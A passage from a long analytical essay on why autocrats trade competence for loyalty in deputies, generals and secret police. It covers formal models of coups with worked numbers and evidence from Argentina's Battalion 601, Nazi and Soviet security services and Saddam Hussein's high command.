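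In the model, every coup attempt removes the ruler, because outsiders take over if the plotters fail. Real rulers can survive a failed coup and purge the army. The army in the model must also choose between two kinds of betrayal that can occur together, as they did in Khartoum in April 2019. Still, the Sudanese generals' behaviour fits the main idea, since they went on to govern on a military council and did not share Bashir's fate.

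### Deputies who could take the ruler's place

In Zakharov's model, the subordinate can at best work for the next ruler, whereas in *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the deputy can become the next ruler. The three summarised their model for *Models of Autocracy*, an American Economic Association conference session held in January 2026.

In one model, the ruler meets a potential deputy whose competence is random and decides whether to appoint him, whereas earlier models assumed that the ruler had a deputy. A competent deputy brings in more rents, the income and other benefits of controlling the state. The two then make a relational contract, an informal bargain that each side keeps because breaking it would leave that side worse off. If the deputy attempts a coup and wins, he becomes the ruler and faces the same choice about a deputy of his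 own.

No court will enforce the bargain between a ruler and his deputy, but the threat of a coup helps hold it together. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) points out that if the ruler cheats, the deputy can punish him by trying to overthrow him. This is often the deputy's only worthwhile alternative to keeping the bargain, because a deputy who resigns may look like a traitor and be killed or imprisoned.

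Able deputies are more dangerous because they are more likely to succeed in a coup and would gain more from success, since they would be better at preventing coups against themselves. Suppose that ruling is worth 1 a year and a failed coup is worth 0. An able deputy has a 50% chance of success and would then keep power each year with probability 0.9, so he could expect to rule for 10 years. A less able deputy has a 30% chance of success and would keep power with probability 0.7, so he could expect to rule for 3.3 years. Attempting a coup is therefore worth 5 to the able deputy and 1 to the other. Even if the able deputy also had only a 30% chance of success, the attempt would be worth 3 to him. To keep either deputy loyal, the ruler has to offer him a bargain worth at least as much as attempting a coup.

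Whether this is worth accepting depends on the ruler as well as the deputy. Gehlbach describes three patterns and names each after a historical figure.

Under the "Idi Amin Principle", the ruler has no stable deputy. Amin ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man, and often served as his own defence minister. Gehlbach expects this pattern when the ruler is too incompetent to count on winning a contest for power, because even a modest deputy would then demand a large share. It is also more likely when office is very lucrative, since every deputy will want it for himself. The American Economic Association abstract calls the relevant income "natural" rents, presumably meaning those the ruler would receive without a deputy's help.

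The "Molotov Principle" describes rulers who choose a moderately competent deputy, because a very weak one contributes too little and a brilliant one is too hard to keep subordinate. Leon Trotsky called Vyacheslav Molotov, Joseph Stalin's right-hand man, "mediocrity personified". Gehlbach thinks this is too harsh but agrees that Molotov lacked Trotsky's brilliance as a strategist and speaker.

The last pattern is the "Atatürk Principle", under which an able ruler appoints an able deputy. For most of his fifteen years in power, Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and military strategist who succeeded him as president of Turkey. A strong ruler is likely to win a contest for power, so an able deputy has less to gain from starting one and is easier to keep loyal. Gehlbach stresses that such partnerships are rare because the right person also has to be available at the right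 time.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the model, shows how one set of incentives can produce all three patterns. Let a be the deputy's ability and r the ruler's, both between 0 and 1. The deputy brings in 10a and costs 1 to employ. His coup would succeed with probability a(1 − r), and power would be worth 40a to him, because a more able deputy would keep it longer. The ruler must therefore pay him 40(1 − r)a² to keep him loyal.

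| Ruler's ability (r) | Deputies worth hiring | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | Amin |
| 0.5 | Ability between 0.14 and 0.36 | Molotov |
| 0.8 | Ability above 0.11 | Atatürk |

The payment needed to keep a deputy loyal rises with the square of his ability, while the income he brings in rises only in proportion to it, so a middling ruler does best not to hire the ablest candidates. If the value of power rises by half, to 60a, the ruler in the second row also does best to hire nobody.

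The historical examples illustrate the patterns but are weak evidence for them. Amin had commanded the army and took power in a coup in 1971, so he had already won the kind of contest he was supposedly too incompetent to win. Stalin is a harder case. He defeated every rival in the party, including Trotsky, so under the model he should have been able to risk a more brilliant deputy than Molotov. Perhaps power in the Soviet Union was so valuable that even Stalin had to be careful, or perhaps no suitable person was available. But if the theory allows both explanations, it could account for almost any deputy he might have chosen.

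### What would tell the models apart

All three models link ability to disloyalty, but they define both terms differently.

| Model | Competence | Betrayal | Why able deputies are less loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakharov | Skill at a task separate from protecting the ruler | Doing less to keep the ruler in power | The next ruler is more likely to hire them |
| Paine | An army's chance of beating outsiders | Defection or a coup | They can expect to survive a change of regime |
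| Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja | Skill at producing rents and at winning and keeping power | A coup | They are more likely to win power and would keep it longer |

One way to distinguish the models is by what the likely successors would do to the old regime's servants. If a strong movement promises to jail or kill all those servants, able people should become more loyal in both Zakharov's model and Paine's. The model of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja gives no reason to expect this, because its threat comes from the deputy himself. Zakharov's and Paine's models differ when the new rulers would keep the army together but dismiss the old ministers. In that case, able ministers should stand by the ruler while competent officers desert him.

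Researchers could also test the models by comparing how long rulers stay in power. Zakharov expects rulers with able deputies to fall sooner. In the model of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, able deputies tend to work for able rulers, who are good at stopping coups, so rulers with able deputies might well last longer than average. Atatürk, for example, held power until he died. The ruler's own ability is important only in this second model, so a researcher would need to measure it independently of how long the ruler survived.

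A deputy's time in the job may also matter. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, study cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa since independence, using a model in which the leader fears that ministers will seize power. They find that a minister's risk of dismissal rises at first and falls once he is firmly established in the regime. This pattern, which Zakharov's and Paine's models barely address, is consistent with insiders becoming dangerous as they gain experience. But a leader who was slow to discover which ministers were useless could also produce it.

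Short tenures under able deputies would also be ambiguous evidence. In Paine's model, rulers choose competent armies when they face strong and radical enemies, and such enemies often win. A researcher who found that rulers with able commanders fell early might take this as support for Zakharov's model, when the rulers had appointed those commanders because they were already in danger.

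## A model in which rulers always pick the ablest general

In every model described so far, a ruler sometimes has good reason to turn down an able deputy. McMahon and Slantchev argue that he never does, because he can keep an able general loyal by giving him fewer troops and weapons. They start from the fact, left out of the usual account of the guardianship dilemma, that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

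### The general's choice

The ruler chooses the general's social group, his competence θ and his military resources m. Members of the group receive a benefit b from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling the country). The ruler gives up nothing to provide this benefit, because it comes from laws and customs that already favour the group. He does give up the resources he provides, so giving the general 0.1 means losing a tenth of what power is worth.

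The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which costs him c. Finally, whoever holds power faces an outside threat of size T, such as a foreign army or a rebellion. The same formula gives the general's chance of winning either fight:

chance of winning = θm / (θm + opponent's resources)

In a coup, the general fights the ruler's own guard, which has resources of 1. The outside threat has resources of T. If the coup fails, the ruler has to meet the threat himself, with the general's resources but a competence of only 1.

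A loyal general receives b if he beats the threat. A rebel receives 1, but only if he beats both the guard and the threat, and he pays c for trying. The general therefore stays loyal if

T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

A larger threat makes the general more loyal, since he would gain little by seizing power only to lose it to an invader. A privileged background (high b) and a costly coup (high c) also make him more loyal.

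Competence and resources enter the condition only as the product θm, which we can call the general's strength. A general with competence 16 and resources of 0.1 is just as dangerous as one with competence 8 and resources of 0.2, and just as good at beating the threat, but he costs half as much. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the ruler should hire the ablest general he can find and, if necessary, cut the general's resources.

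### What the ruler gives up

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25, c at 0.30 and θ at 16. If the threat is 1 and the ruler ignores the risk of a coup, his best allocation is 0.19. This gives the general a strength of 3 and a 0.75 chance of beating the threat. Loyalty is then worth 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, to the general, while a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.26, so he rebels. The ruler prevents this by cutting the allocation to 0.14. Both choices are now worth 0.17 and the general stays loyal, but his chance of beating the threat drops to 0.69.

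If the threat is 4, the best allocation is 0.25, and the ruler can safely provide all of it. The general has only an even chance of beating this enemy, so loyalty is worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.10. The ruler is still worse off than before, because the enemy is more likely to defeat him. With these parameters, the ruler has to hold resources back whenever the threat is between 1 and about 3.3.

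The next table shows how the ruler fares with generals of different ability when the threat is 1. The last column is the ruler's chance of survival minus what he spends.

| Competence θ | Resources the ruler provides | Chance of beating the threat | Ruler's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 65% | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 69% | 0.62 |

Once a general's competence exceeds about 10, the fear of a coup limits the resources the ruler can give him, and an abler general saves the ruler money without making him safer. The case for the ablest general therefore depends on resources being expensive. A ruler who cared only about survival would have no reason to prefer one of these generals to another, because he could give any of them just enough resources to reach the highest safe strength.

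The result also holds only within a social group. McMahon and Slantchev note that it requires the privileged group to contain competent people, which they think likely because privilege often brings better schooling. But suppose the ablest candidate, with competence 16, comes from an excluded group whose members receive a benefit of only 0.05. The ruler could trust him with only a small allocation, and he would beat the threat 57% of the time. An insider with competence 12 and a benefit of 0.35 would stay loyal with a full allocation and win 71% of the time. The ruler does better to hire the less competent insider, so he still faces a form of the loyalty-competence trade-off.

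### When the general knows more than the ruler

If the ruler knows the size of the threat, he can always find a safe allocation, and coups never happen. Since real coups do happen, McMahon and Slantchev add a second version in which only the general knows whether the threat is small or large. The general cannot easily convince the ruler of the threat's size, because the ruler knows that generals have reason to exaggerate threats to get more resources.

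The ruler must choose between an allocation that is safe whether the threat is small or large and a larger one that is safe only if the threat is large. With the same parameters, a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4, his chances of survival are as follows.

| Allocation | If the threat is small | If the threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 69%, general loyal | 35%, general loyal |
| 0.25 | 4%, general attempts a coup | 50%, general loyal |

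Overestimating the threat is a much worse mistake than underestimating it. The ruler would have to defeat the coup and then beat the threat without a general, with only a one-in-five chance of succeeding at each. He should choose the larger allocation only if he is at least 96% sure that the threat is large. Unless he is certain, he will still give slightly less than 0.25.

The ruler still does best with the ablest general, but he accepts more risk of a coup as ability rises. An abler general needs fewer resources to meet a large threat, so the ruler should prepare for one even when he is less sure that it exists. With a general of competence 32, he should choose the larger allocation if he is at least 88% sure that the threat is large, and with one of competence 100, if he is at least 82% sure. Rulers who followed this advice could suffer more coups under abler generals, so finding that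 able commanders led many coups would not show that the rulers should have appointed worse ones.

Egorov and Sonin's vizier betrays the ruler when he thinks the enemy is strong, whereas McMahon and Slantchev's general rebels when the enemy is weak, because he will have to fight that enemy himself. The two models can therefore be tested against each other.

McMahon and Slantchev point to two studies that found fewer coups when a country was at war or in an international crisis. They suggest that war makes the seriousness of the threat clear to both the ruler and the military. But war could also prevent coups by keeping officers busy at the front, or by making it harder to know who would join a plot. The finding is also uncertain. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found no clear link between coup attempts and armed conflict in the previous year, although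 it counted civil wars as well as wars between states.

### Threats that end when the ruler falls

The argument that threats produce loyalty holds only if the threat outlasts the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Mali, where the state still faced a Tuareg rebellion after soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012. Similarly, Syria's conflict with Israel continued through eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970.

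Protesters who want only the ruler to resign are a different kind of threat, because a coup may satisfy them. The Sudanese generals could hope to calm the crowds in Khartoum by removing Bashir, and larger crowds gave them more reason to do it. In the example with a threat of 4, suppose that the threat disappears once the general takes over. A coup is then worth 0.80 − 0.30, or 0.50, to him, compared with 0.125 for loyalty. To keep him loyal, the ruler must cut the general's strength from 4 to about 0.5, which leaves the general an 11% chance of beating the threat.

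This weakens the claim that rulers can safely arm their generals against a serious threat, but not the advice to hire the ablest. An able general with few resources still costs less than a weak one with more, because the general's choice still depends only on θm. Rulers would have a reason to hire a less able general only if something broke the link between competence and resources.

### Resources that the ruler cannot ration

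One possibility is that the ruler cannot adjust resources finely. Suppose that guarding the capital takes a garrison worth 0.25, and that a smaller one would be useless. Against a threat of 1, a general of competence 16 would have a strength of 4 and would rebel. The highest safe strength is about 2.2, so the ruler does best to choose a general of competence about 8.8, the ablest he can safely appoint. A military junta may face a similar constraint, because officers who rule through the army can hardly cut its funds severely.

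Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, tested a similar choice in a laboratory. Participants who led a group picked a commander for a war. Leaders who could lose their position in a coup chose a loyal commander over an abler one more often than leaders who faced elections or could not be removed, even though there was no disagreement about the enemy. However, they were not removed for losing the war, so ability was less valuable to them than it is to McMahon and Slantchev's ruler.

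Cutting the army's resources may also anger it. Leon, in *Loyalty for Sale?*, finds that coups are more likely when military spending is low as a share of national income, and concludes that soldiers may stage them to get more money. A colleague of Leon's, writing for Econlib (2016), reports that raising spending by one standard deviation lowers the probability of a coup in the following years from 18% to 8%. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, by contrast, a cut makes a coup less likely to succeed without making the general want one more. If the cut from 0.19 to 0.14 also lowered his benefit b from 0.25 to 0.20, he would rebel, and the ruler would have to cut further, to 0.12.

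McMahon and Slantchev respond to similar findings by arguing that military budgets combine weapons with salaries and pensions. Weapons make an army more capable of a coup, while good pay makes it less willing to attempt one, so total spending is a poor measure of either effect. Choulis and colleagues get closer to separating the two effects by counting armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers and controlling for spending. They estimate that the yearly chance of a coup attempt falls from 3.5% for an army at zero on their logarithmic scale to 1.8% for one at the third quartile.

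Choulis and colleagues think heavier weapons deter coup plotters, because a plot that splits the army would lead to a much bloodier fight. In the model, this would mean a higher c, and a rise from 0.30 to 0.375 would be enough to make the full allocation of 0.19 safe. A ruler who sends an army fewer tanks may therefore gain less safety than the formula for winning a coup implies.

### Power that comes with the post

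A security chief has informers, files and access to the ruler whatever his budget. Suppose these are worth 0.2 in resources and the ruler cannot take them away. Even with no budget, a chief of competence 16 has a strength of 3.2, above the safe limit of 2.2 for a threat of 1. Unless the ruler can find someone from a more privileged group or make a coup more costly, he has to appoint a chief with a competence of at most about 11.

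Salah Gosh's part in the fall of Bashir fits this version better than the original. Most of what he did required little money, and his men helped most by doing nothing. Paine includes this form of betrayal in his model, but McMahon and Slantchev leave it out. With a smaller budget, Gosh might have had fewer men to hold back, but Bashir would still have asked him about the protest camp.

Rationing is easier with weapons of little use in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev mention submarines and fighter jets, which a ruler can buy with little danger to himself. A secret police force's equipment is much more useful in a coup, because the force exists to watch and arrest people inside the country.

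### Skill at plotting

McMahon and Slantchev use a single number, θ, for a general's skill against the guard and against the outside threat, but the two skills may differ. A general with a competence of 16 in battle might be such a good plotter that any coup he attempted would succeed. He stays loyal only if his chance of beating the threat is no more than c/(1 − b), or 40%, so the ruler cannot trust him with enough resources to do better than that. A less able general, with a competence of 8 at both tasks, wins 65% of the time against a threat of 1. The ruler should hire him because he gives a higher net payoff, 0.42 compared with 0.36.

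A smaller talent for plotting might not change the ruler's decision. If the brilliant general were four times as good at plotting as at fighting, the ruler could trust him with 0.07 in resources, and the general would win 53% of the time. The saving in resources would bring the ruler's net payoff to 0.46, so the ruler would hire the brilliant general despite being less likely to survive. A ruler who cared only about survival would still choose the other general.

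Evidence on military training suggests that skilled officers can pose a danger that rulers fail to offset. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, argue that American training of foreign officers makes armies more powerful relative to their governments. Savage, in *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, reports that the yearly risk of a coup doubles from 1% to 2% with such training. If rulers responded as McMahon and Slantchev recommend, they would cut the resources of better-trained officers until the extra danger was gone. But the United States does not choose at random which armies to train, so the training may not be the cause of the higher risk.

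Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster argue in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* (2019) that training at military academies also creates networks of officers who can later coordinate a coup. A general with many such contacts is better at plotting but not necessarily better at war.

*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) argues more broadly that many of the skills that win conventional wars also make an army more threatening at home, so regimes that fear coups are unlikely to build the most capable army they can. McMahon and Slantchev's answer, to control resources instead, works less well for a secret police chief than for a general, because the chief's job is to know how people hide plots and he can use that knowledge to hide his own.

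## Personnel records of secret police officers

The models reach conflicting conclusions about whether rulers should hire able people, and none shows whom real regimes hired. Few regimes have left secret police records good enough to settle the matter, but Argentina's last dictatorship did. Scharpf and Gläßel (2020), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, compared the army officers who joined its secret police with all the officers who could have joined. Those who had done worst at the military academy were more than three times as likely to join as those who had done best. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that officers with stalled careers volunteered for work that others avoided. In Egorov and Sonin's models, by contrast, the ruler picks weak deputies on purpose.

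### The officers of Battalion 601

Intelligence Battalion 601 was the army unit at the centre of the Argentine state's campaign against suspected subversives between 1975 and 1983. After generals led by Jorge Videla overthrew President Isabel Perón in March 1976, the battalion reported directly to the ruling junta and the army command. Other intelligence agencies and regular army units had to give it their information. One of its three departments, Central Reunión, ran seven task forces that infiltrated organisations, spied on citizens and kidnapped suspects. Most of the people they took to secret detention centres died there after torture. The other two departments handled counter-espionage and logistics.

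In 2015 Argentina's justice ministry published the names of the battalion's members. Scharpf and Gläßel matched these names with career records from more than 20 archives. Their data cover the 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. They measure each officer's early performance by his place in his graduating class:

graduation rank = (place in class − 1) / (class size − 1) × 100

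The best graduate in a class scores 0 and the worst scores 100. Academic work and military leadership made up about 80% of the final grade, and athletics and discipline made up the rest.

Scharpf and Gläßel then used logistic regression, a method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how an officer's odds of ever serving in the battalion varied with his graduation rank. They also took account of his branch (infantry or cavalry), his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate in his home province, the length of his training and the share of it that took place under military governments.

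Graduation rank mattered in every version of the analysis. A typical infantry officer had a predicted chance of 0.025 of serving in the battalion if he graduated at the top of his class and 0.09 if he graduated at the bottom. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, an increase of 260%, not the 360% that Scharpf and Gläßel report. The estimates are fairly imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.02 to 0.04 at the top and 0.05 to 0.14 at the bottom.

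The odds of serving in the secret police were about 1.7 times as high for infantry officers, who tended to come from poorer and more nationalist families, as for officers outside the infantry and cavalry. They were about twice as high for officers trained entirely under military governments as for those trained entirely under civilian ones. Scharpf and Gläßel treat training under military governments as a sign of exposure to counter-revolutionary doctrine, so beliefs may have played some part alongside career concerns.

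Even together, all these factors poorly predict which individuals joined. The regressions have a pseudo R² between 0.02 and 0.04, so they fit the data only slightly better than a model that gives every officer the same chance. Even at the bottom of the class, 91 of 100 infantry officers served elsewhere. The simplest regression implies that about 39% of the battalion's officers came from the bottom quarter of their class, 14% from the top quarter, and about a third from the top half. Weak graduates were clearly over-represented, but the word "dominate" in the paper's title is a little strong.

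### Why a stalled officer would volunteer

The Argentine army promoted on merit and forced out officers repeatedly passed over for promotion. The best graduates went on to advanced training and were much more likely to become generals. Most of those at the bottom had to leave as mid-level officers, often without the management skills needed for a good civilian job.

Secret police work offered weak graduates another route to promotion. It was distressing and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects had little reason to do it, but a weak graduate who did it well could show the regime his commitment. Suppose every officer values promotion at 10 and needs an expected gain of more than 2 to outweigh the distress of serving in the battalion. If service raises a top graduate's chance of promotion from 80% to 90%, he gains 1 and stays away. If it raises a weak graduate's chance from 10%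 to 40%, he gains 3 and volunteers.

The records support several steps of this argument. Weak graduates were more likely to retire early and less likely to receive advanced training. Serving in the battalion seems to have helped officers' careers. Its members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average, and retired at higher ranks, than officers of similar class rank from the same graduating years. In a summary of the study for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Scharpf and Gläßel write that these benefits were largest for the weakest graduates.

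They consider the 16 months a cautious estimate, because several officers implicated in repression faced discharge after the junta fell in 1983. But the estimate could also be too high, because an officer who joined the battalion in 1979 must still have been in the army that year, whereas an officer in the comparison group could have left in 1976. Some of the extra service may therefore be a condition of joining rather than a reward for it.

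Career pressure can make officers loyal, because an officer who needs the regime's gratitude to get promoted has a strong reason to obey it. Some rulers seem to have understood this. Alexandru Drăghici, an interior minister in communist Romania, knew that his secret police had little training or general knowledge, but thought their revolutionary enthusiasm made up for it.

The argument resembles Zakharov's, in which less able subordinates are more loyal because the next ruler is less likely to rehire them. However, low ability is only one reason a career might stall. In the University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?*, Scharpf says that many well-educated people in Weimar Germany were willing to serve Hitler's regime because there were too few jobs for graduates. If he is right, a ruler can sometimes avoid the loyalty-competence trade-off by recruiting able people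 whose prospects are poor for other reasons.

### Did the generals choose them?

Officers could state each year where they wanted to serve, and the general staff made the decision. A former member of the battalion told Scharpf and Gläßel that it had no specific entry requirements. The personnel records show who served but not who applied or was rejected, so they cannot separate the officers' choices from the staff's. The same gap between strong and weak graduates would appear if 9% of both groups applied and the staff rejected most of the strong applicants.

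Some secret police forces preferred weak candidates. Scharpf and Gläßel open their paper with a Greek military police officer's remark about recruitment: "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." They think the Argentine junta also had reasons to welcome the weak officers who came forward, since able ones might refuse unpleasant orders or stand aside in a crisis. In their account, the ruler's selection and the officers' self-selection reinforce each other, because the officers a nervous ruler would prefer are also the most eager to join.

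Assignments within the battalion are one piece of evidence for deliberate choice. Commanders alone decided which department a new member joined, and during the unit's first five years they were more likely to send weak graduates to Central Reunión, the department that carried out the kidnappings. Scharpf and Gläßel infer that the regime placed the officers under the most career pressure where it most needed loyalty. But the commanders may have thought that counter-espionage and logistics required better students.

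Class rank strongly predicted promotion in the rest of the army, but Scharpf and Gläßel found no significant link between the two inside the battalion. They suggest that superiors who had joined because of their own poor records favoured subordinates who would not outshine them. With only 152 members, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The battalion may also have rewarded skills that the academy did not test.

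Top graduates were the most likely to become generals, which suggests that the junta did not fear able officers as a group. If it had, it would have worried most about those who commanded many troops. Volunteering by weak officers explains the contrast with the secret police better than a general preference for less able men does.

### When stalled careers lead to coups

Scharpf and Gläßel extended the argument in *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (Oxford University Press, February 2026). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), the book uses career data on 15,000 Argentine officers, along with case studies of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia.

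The book adds a second way for an officer to rescue his career. *Forcing and detouring* (Brown, 2026) quotes a passage from the book that defines career pressure as the fear that comes from any obstacle to keeping a job or advancing in it. Officers under this pressure may "detour" by applying for unpopular assignments, such as secret police work, hoping the current regime will reward them. They may instead "force" their way up by joining a coup attempt, hoping to be rewarded by the next regime.

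The same weak officer can therefore be loyal or dangerous, depending on what the ruler offers him. Matthews, who reviewed the book, explains that the ruler's choice depends on how much repression the regime needs. Underachievers rebel when the regime gives them no way to advance. Able officers may also rebel if the regime systematically promotes the peers who do its violent work.

In Zakharov's model and in Egorov and Sonin's, a less able deputy is the safer choice for a ruler. But if career pressure is the main motive, a mediocre officer is safe only while he can see a chance of promotion, and every post the ruler gives him may turn an abler rival against the ruler. He would also serve a successor who promised him more.

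In an essay on the book, *The Secret Police Playbook*, Scharpf and Gläßel describe how a leader can create career pressure instead of waiting for it. He sets up a well-funded new force with low entry standards, makes jobs in the existing services less secure, and signals publicly that he will protect members of the new force who break the law. Scharpf and Gläßel see these steps in the recent growth of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but acknowledge that nobody has published a systematic breakdown of its recruits.

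### Evidence from Germany and The Gambia

No German dataset compares with the Argentine one, so the book relies on individual biographies. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) recounts two of them. Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer, left the state theatre in Kassel in 1935 to run the cultural department of the SD, the Nazi intelligence service. In 1941 he joined one of the Einsatzgruppen, the units that murdered Jews in Eastern Europe. He said he had started there as a translator, but he later ordered many executions and carried some out himself. Ernst Biberstein, a Protestant pastor, worked at the ministry for church affairs and spied for the SD. When the ministry became dissatisfied with his work, he moved to the SD and the SS. In 1942 he took command of a killing unit in Kyiv.

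Their superiors encouraged competition. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, favoured periodically thinning the ranks so that those who remained would work harder, knowing that promotion was uncertain. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SD, described service in the Einsatzgruppen as a chance to prove oneself and earn distinction.

Biberstein fits the theory well, since he turned to the SS after his ministry career stalled. Klingelhöfer fits it less well because he already had a comfortable office job. Both men also had strong political commitments. Biberstein was among the first pastors to join the Nazi Party, and Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and written a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons on Russia. A few biographies cannot show whether ambition or belief mattered more, especially since Himmler and Heydrich chose the commanders personally.

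The German cases also weaken the link between career pressure and low ability. The 2020 paper cites evidence that Nazi leaders gave well-educated secret policemen administrative posts and left hands-on repression to those with poor records. Yet according to DW, the upper ranks of the Einsatzgruppen included lawyers, professors and art historians. Many were new to police work and may have felt they had to prove themselves, but they had not failed in education.

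The Gambian case concerns the rule of Dawda Jawara, whom soldiers overthrew in 1994, so it is presumably more relevant to coups than to secret police recruitment. Matthews admires the Argentine data but is less convinced that the findings apply to Germany, the Soviet Union or The Gambia, for which the book has no comparable records. He also thinks the book doesn't settle how a force full of underachievers affects the civilians it watches. Scharpf and Gläßel suggested in their earlier paper that such agents may cause more suffering because they lack the skill to target the regime's enemies selectively, but they did not test this.

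The blog post *Are You Mediocre?*, by macdonnchada, relies on a newspaper account of the book and raises a different objection. The navy, the police and the state intelligence service also kidnapped and killed people in Argentina, and the navy ran one of the most notorious detention centres. Defeating subversion was the armed forces' main aim, not a secondary task for their weaker members, and repression on that scale required capable organisers.

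This objection limits what the finding about Battalion 601 shows, without refuting it. The comparison group contains every army officer outside the battalion, and some of them probably took part in repression too. The study therefore shows that weak graduates were more likely to join this one unit, but not that able officers took no part in repression.

### Schooling in the Soviet secret police

Soviet records cover much more senior officials. In *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953*, Petrov (2001) collected biographical data on the leaders of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry and secret police. These leaders include the national commissars and their deputies, the heads of central departments, and the chiefs in the republics and regions.

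| Date | Number of leaders | Primary schooling only | Secondary, complete or not | Higher, complete or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1934 | 96 | 40.6% | 41.6% | 15.6% |
| March 1937 | 111 | 37.8% | 44.1% | 16.2% |
| September 1938 | 150 | 42.6% | 39.3% | 10.0% |
| July 1939 | 153 | 18.9% | 36.0% | 37.9% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some records are incomplete. Petrov concludes that Stalin relied on half-educated men to carry out the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938. Zolotarev's *Leading staff of NKVD of Soviet Ukraine during «the Great terror» (1936-1938)* likewise describes low education as one of the distinctive features of the republic's NKVD leaders.

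The share of secret police leaders with only primary schooling was about the same in 1934 as in 1937, so Stalin did not pick these men for the Terror because they were poorly schooled. About 70% of the 1934 leaders had joined the secret police between 1917 and 1920, and they owed their careers to service in the revolution and the civil war. Their lack of education did not earn them lasting trust either, as the regime arrested 241 of the 322 people who held leadership posts at some point between July 1934 and September 1938.

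The figures also lack a comparison group like the one in the Argentine study. NKVD leaders were far better educated than the people they commanded. In July 1935, 74.6% of all operational security staff had only primary schooling and 1.6% had a higher education. But to show that the secret police attracted or selected weaker people, a researcher would have to compare its leaders with party officials or factory managers of the same generation.

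Schooling was a poor measure of competence. Petrov finds that the leaders with the most experience in the secret police tended to have the least education. When Lavrenty Beria took over the NKVD in late 1938, the party sent in better-educated officials with almost no police training. Several who became regional chiefs could not do the job, and in 1940 the regime replaced them with experienced men who had less schooling. But most of the newcomers learned the work, and many became generals.

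### From junior officers to security chiefs

Class rank has a similar weakness as a measure of ability. It reflects performance in lessons, leadership exercises and sport, and a poor student may still be good at running informers or breaking a suspect's cover story. Egorov and Sonin's models treat competence as the ability to judge threats to the regime, and nobody knows whether weak graduates were worse at that.

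The study also lacks a direct measure of loyalty, which Scharpf and Gläßel infer from the officers' incentives and the work they agreed to do. An officer who kidnapped students to earn a promotion might still abandon the junta if it seemed about to fall, and the personnel records do not show how the battalion's members would have acted in such a crisis.

How far the finding applies elsewhere depends partly on how the army promotes its officers. Prussian advisers had helped make the Argentine officer corps unusually meritocratic, so a bad start at the academy did lasting damage to an officer's career. Where promotion depends on family or ethnic ties, Scharpf and Gläßel expect the career pressure to fall on officers without patrons, who may be competent. They also expect less reliance on underachievers where rival intelligence agencies compete to perform well, where a regime has lasted long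 enough to train people who are both loyal and competent, and where secret police work is less violent and so deters fewer good candidates.

The study is hard to apply to security chiefs mainly because most of the battalion's members were junior officers. Colonels commanded the unit and lieutenant colonels ran its departments, but Scharpf and Gläßel get the same results when they exclude everyone above junior rank, so the findings depend on lieutenants and captains. A lieutenant in a task force cannot overthrow a government on his own, so the fear of betrayal central to the models hardly applies to him. A regime may accept mediocrity at his level while demanding ability from his commander.

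A later study of the same army suggests that the regime treated commanders differently. The Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments* describes research by Gläßel, González and Scharpf on field commands. The most desirable commands were close to an officer's home region, and they tended to go to highly skilled officers who had waited a long time for a command and had reason to feel resentful. The regime seems to have tried to win the loyalty of able men who might turn against it by giving them the posts they most wanted, rather than passing them over.

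## Appointment and purge records of generals and ministers

Records of generals and ministers match the choice described in the models more closely than records of junior secret police officers do. But they are harder to interpret, because there are few senior posts and rulers seldom give honest reasons for appointing or dismissing the people who hold them.

### Saddam Hussein's generals after the war with Iran

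Scholars often cite Saddam Hussein as a ruler who put loyalty first. When his army invaded Iran in September 1980, many of its commanders were Baath Party loyalists who turned out to be poor soldiers. The army advanced so slowly that Iran, still in disorder after its revolution, had time to assemble a force that pushed it back. Saddam then replaced many of these commanders, and the army performed better.

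McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts that rulers always want the ablest general. They think Saddam mistakenly believed that a good Baathist would also be a good officer, and that he corrected himself when the war proved him wrong. They admit that their model cannot explain his initial mistake, because it assumes that rulers can see how competent a general is.

The end of the war with Iran in 1988 allowed a better test. If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because he needed them for the war, he should now have replaced them with cronies, but if McMahon and Slantchev were right, he should have kept them even without the threat. They identified 27 men, apart from Saddam, who belonged to the high command in 1987 or 1988, including the defence minister and the commanders of the navy and the seven army corps, and traced what had become of each by 1990 or 1991.

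| What happened to the commander | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept the same position | 11 |
| Rose to a higher position | 8 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Died in combat | 1 |
| Died in an accident | 1 |
| Unknown | 4 |

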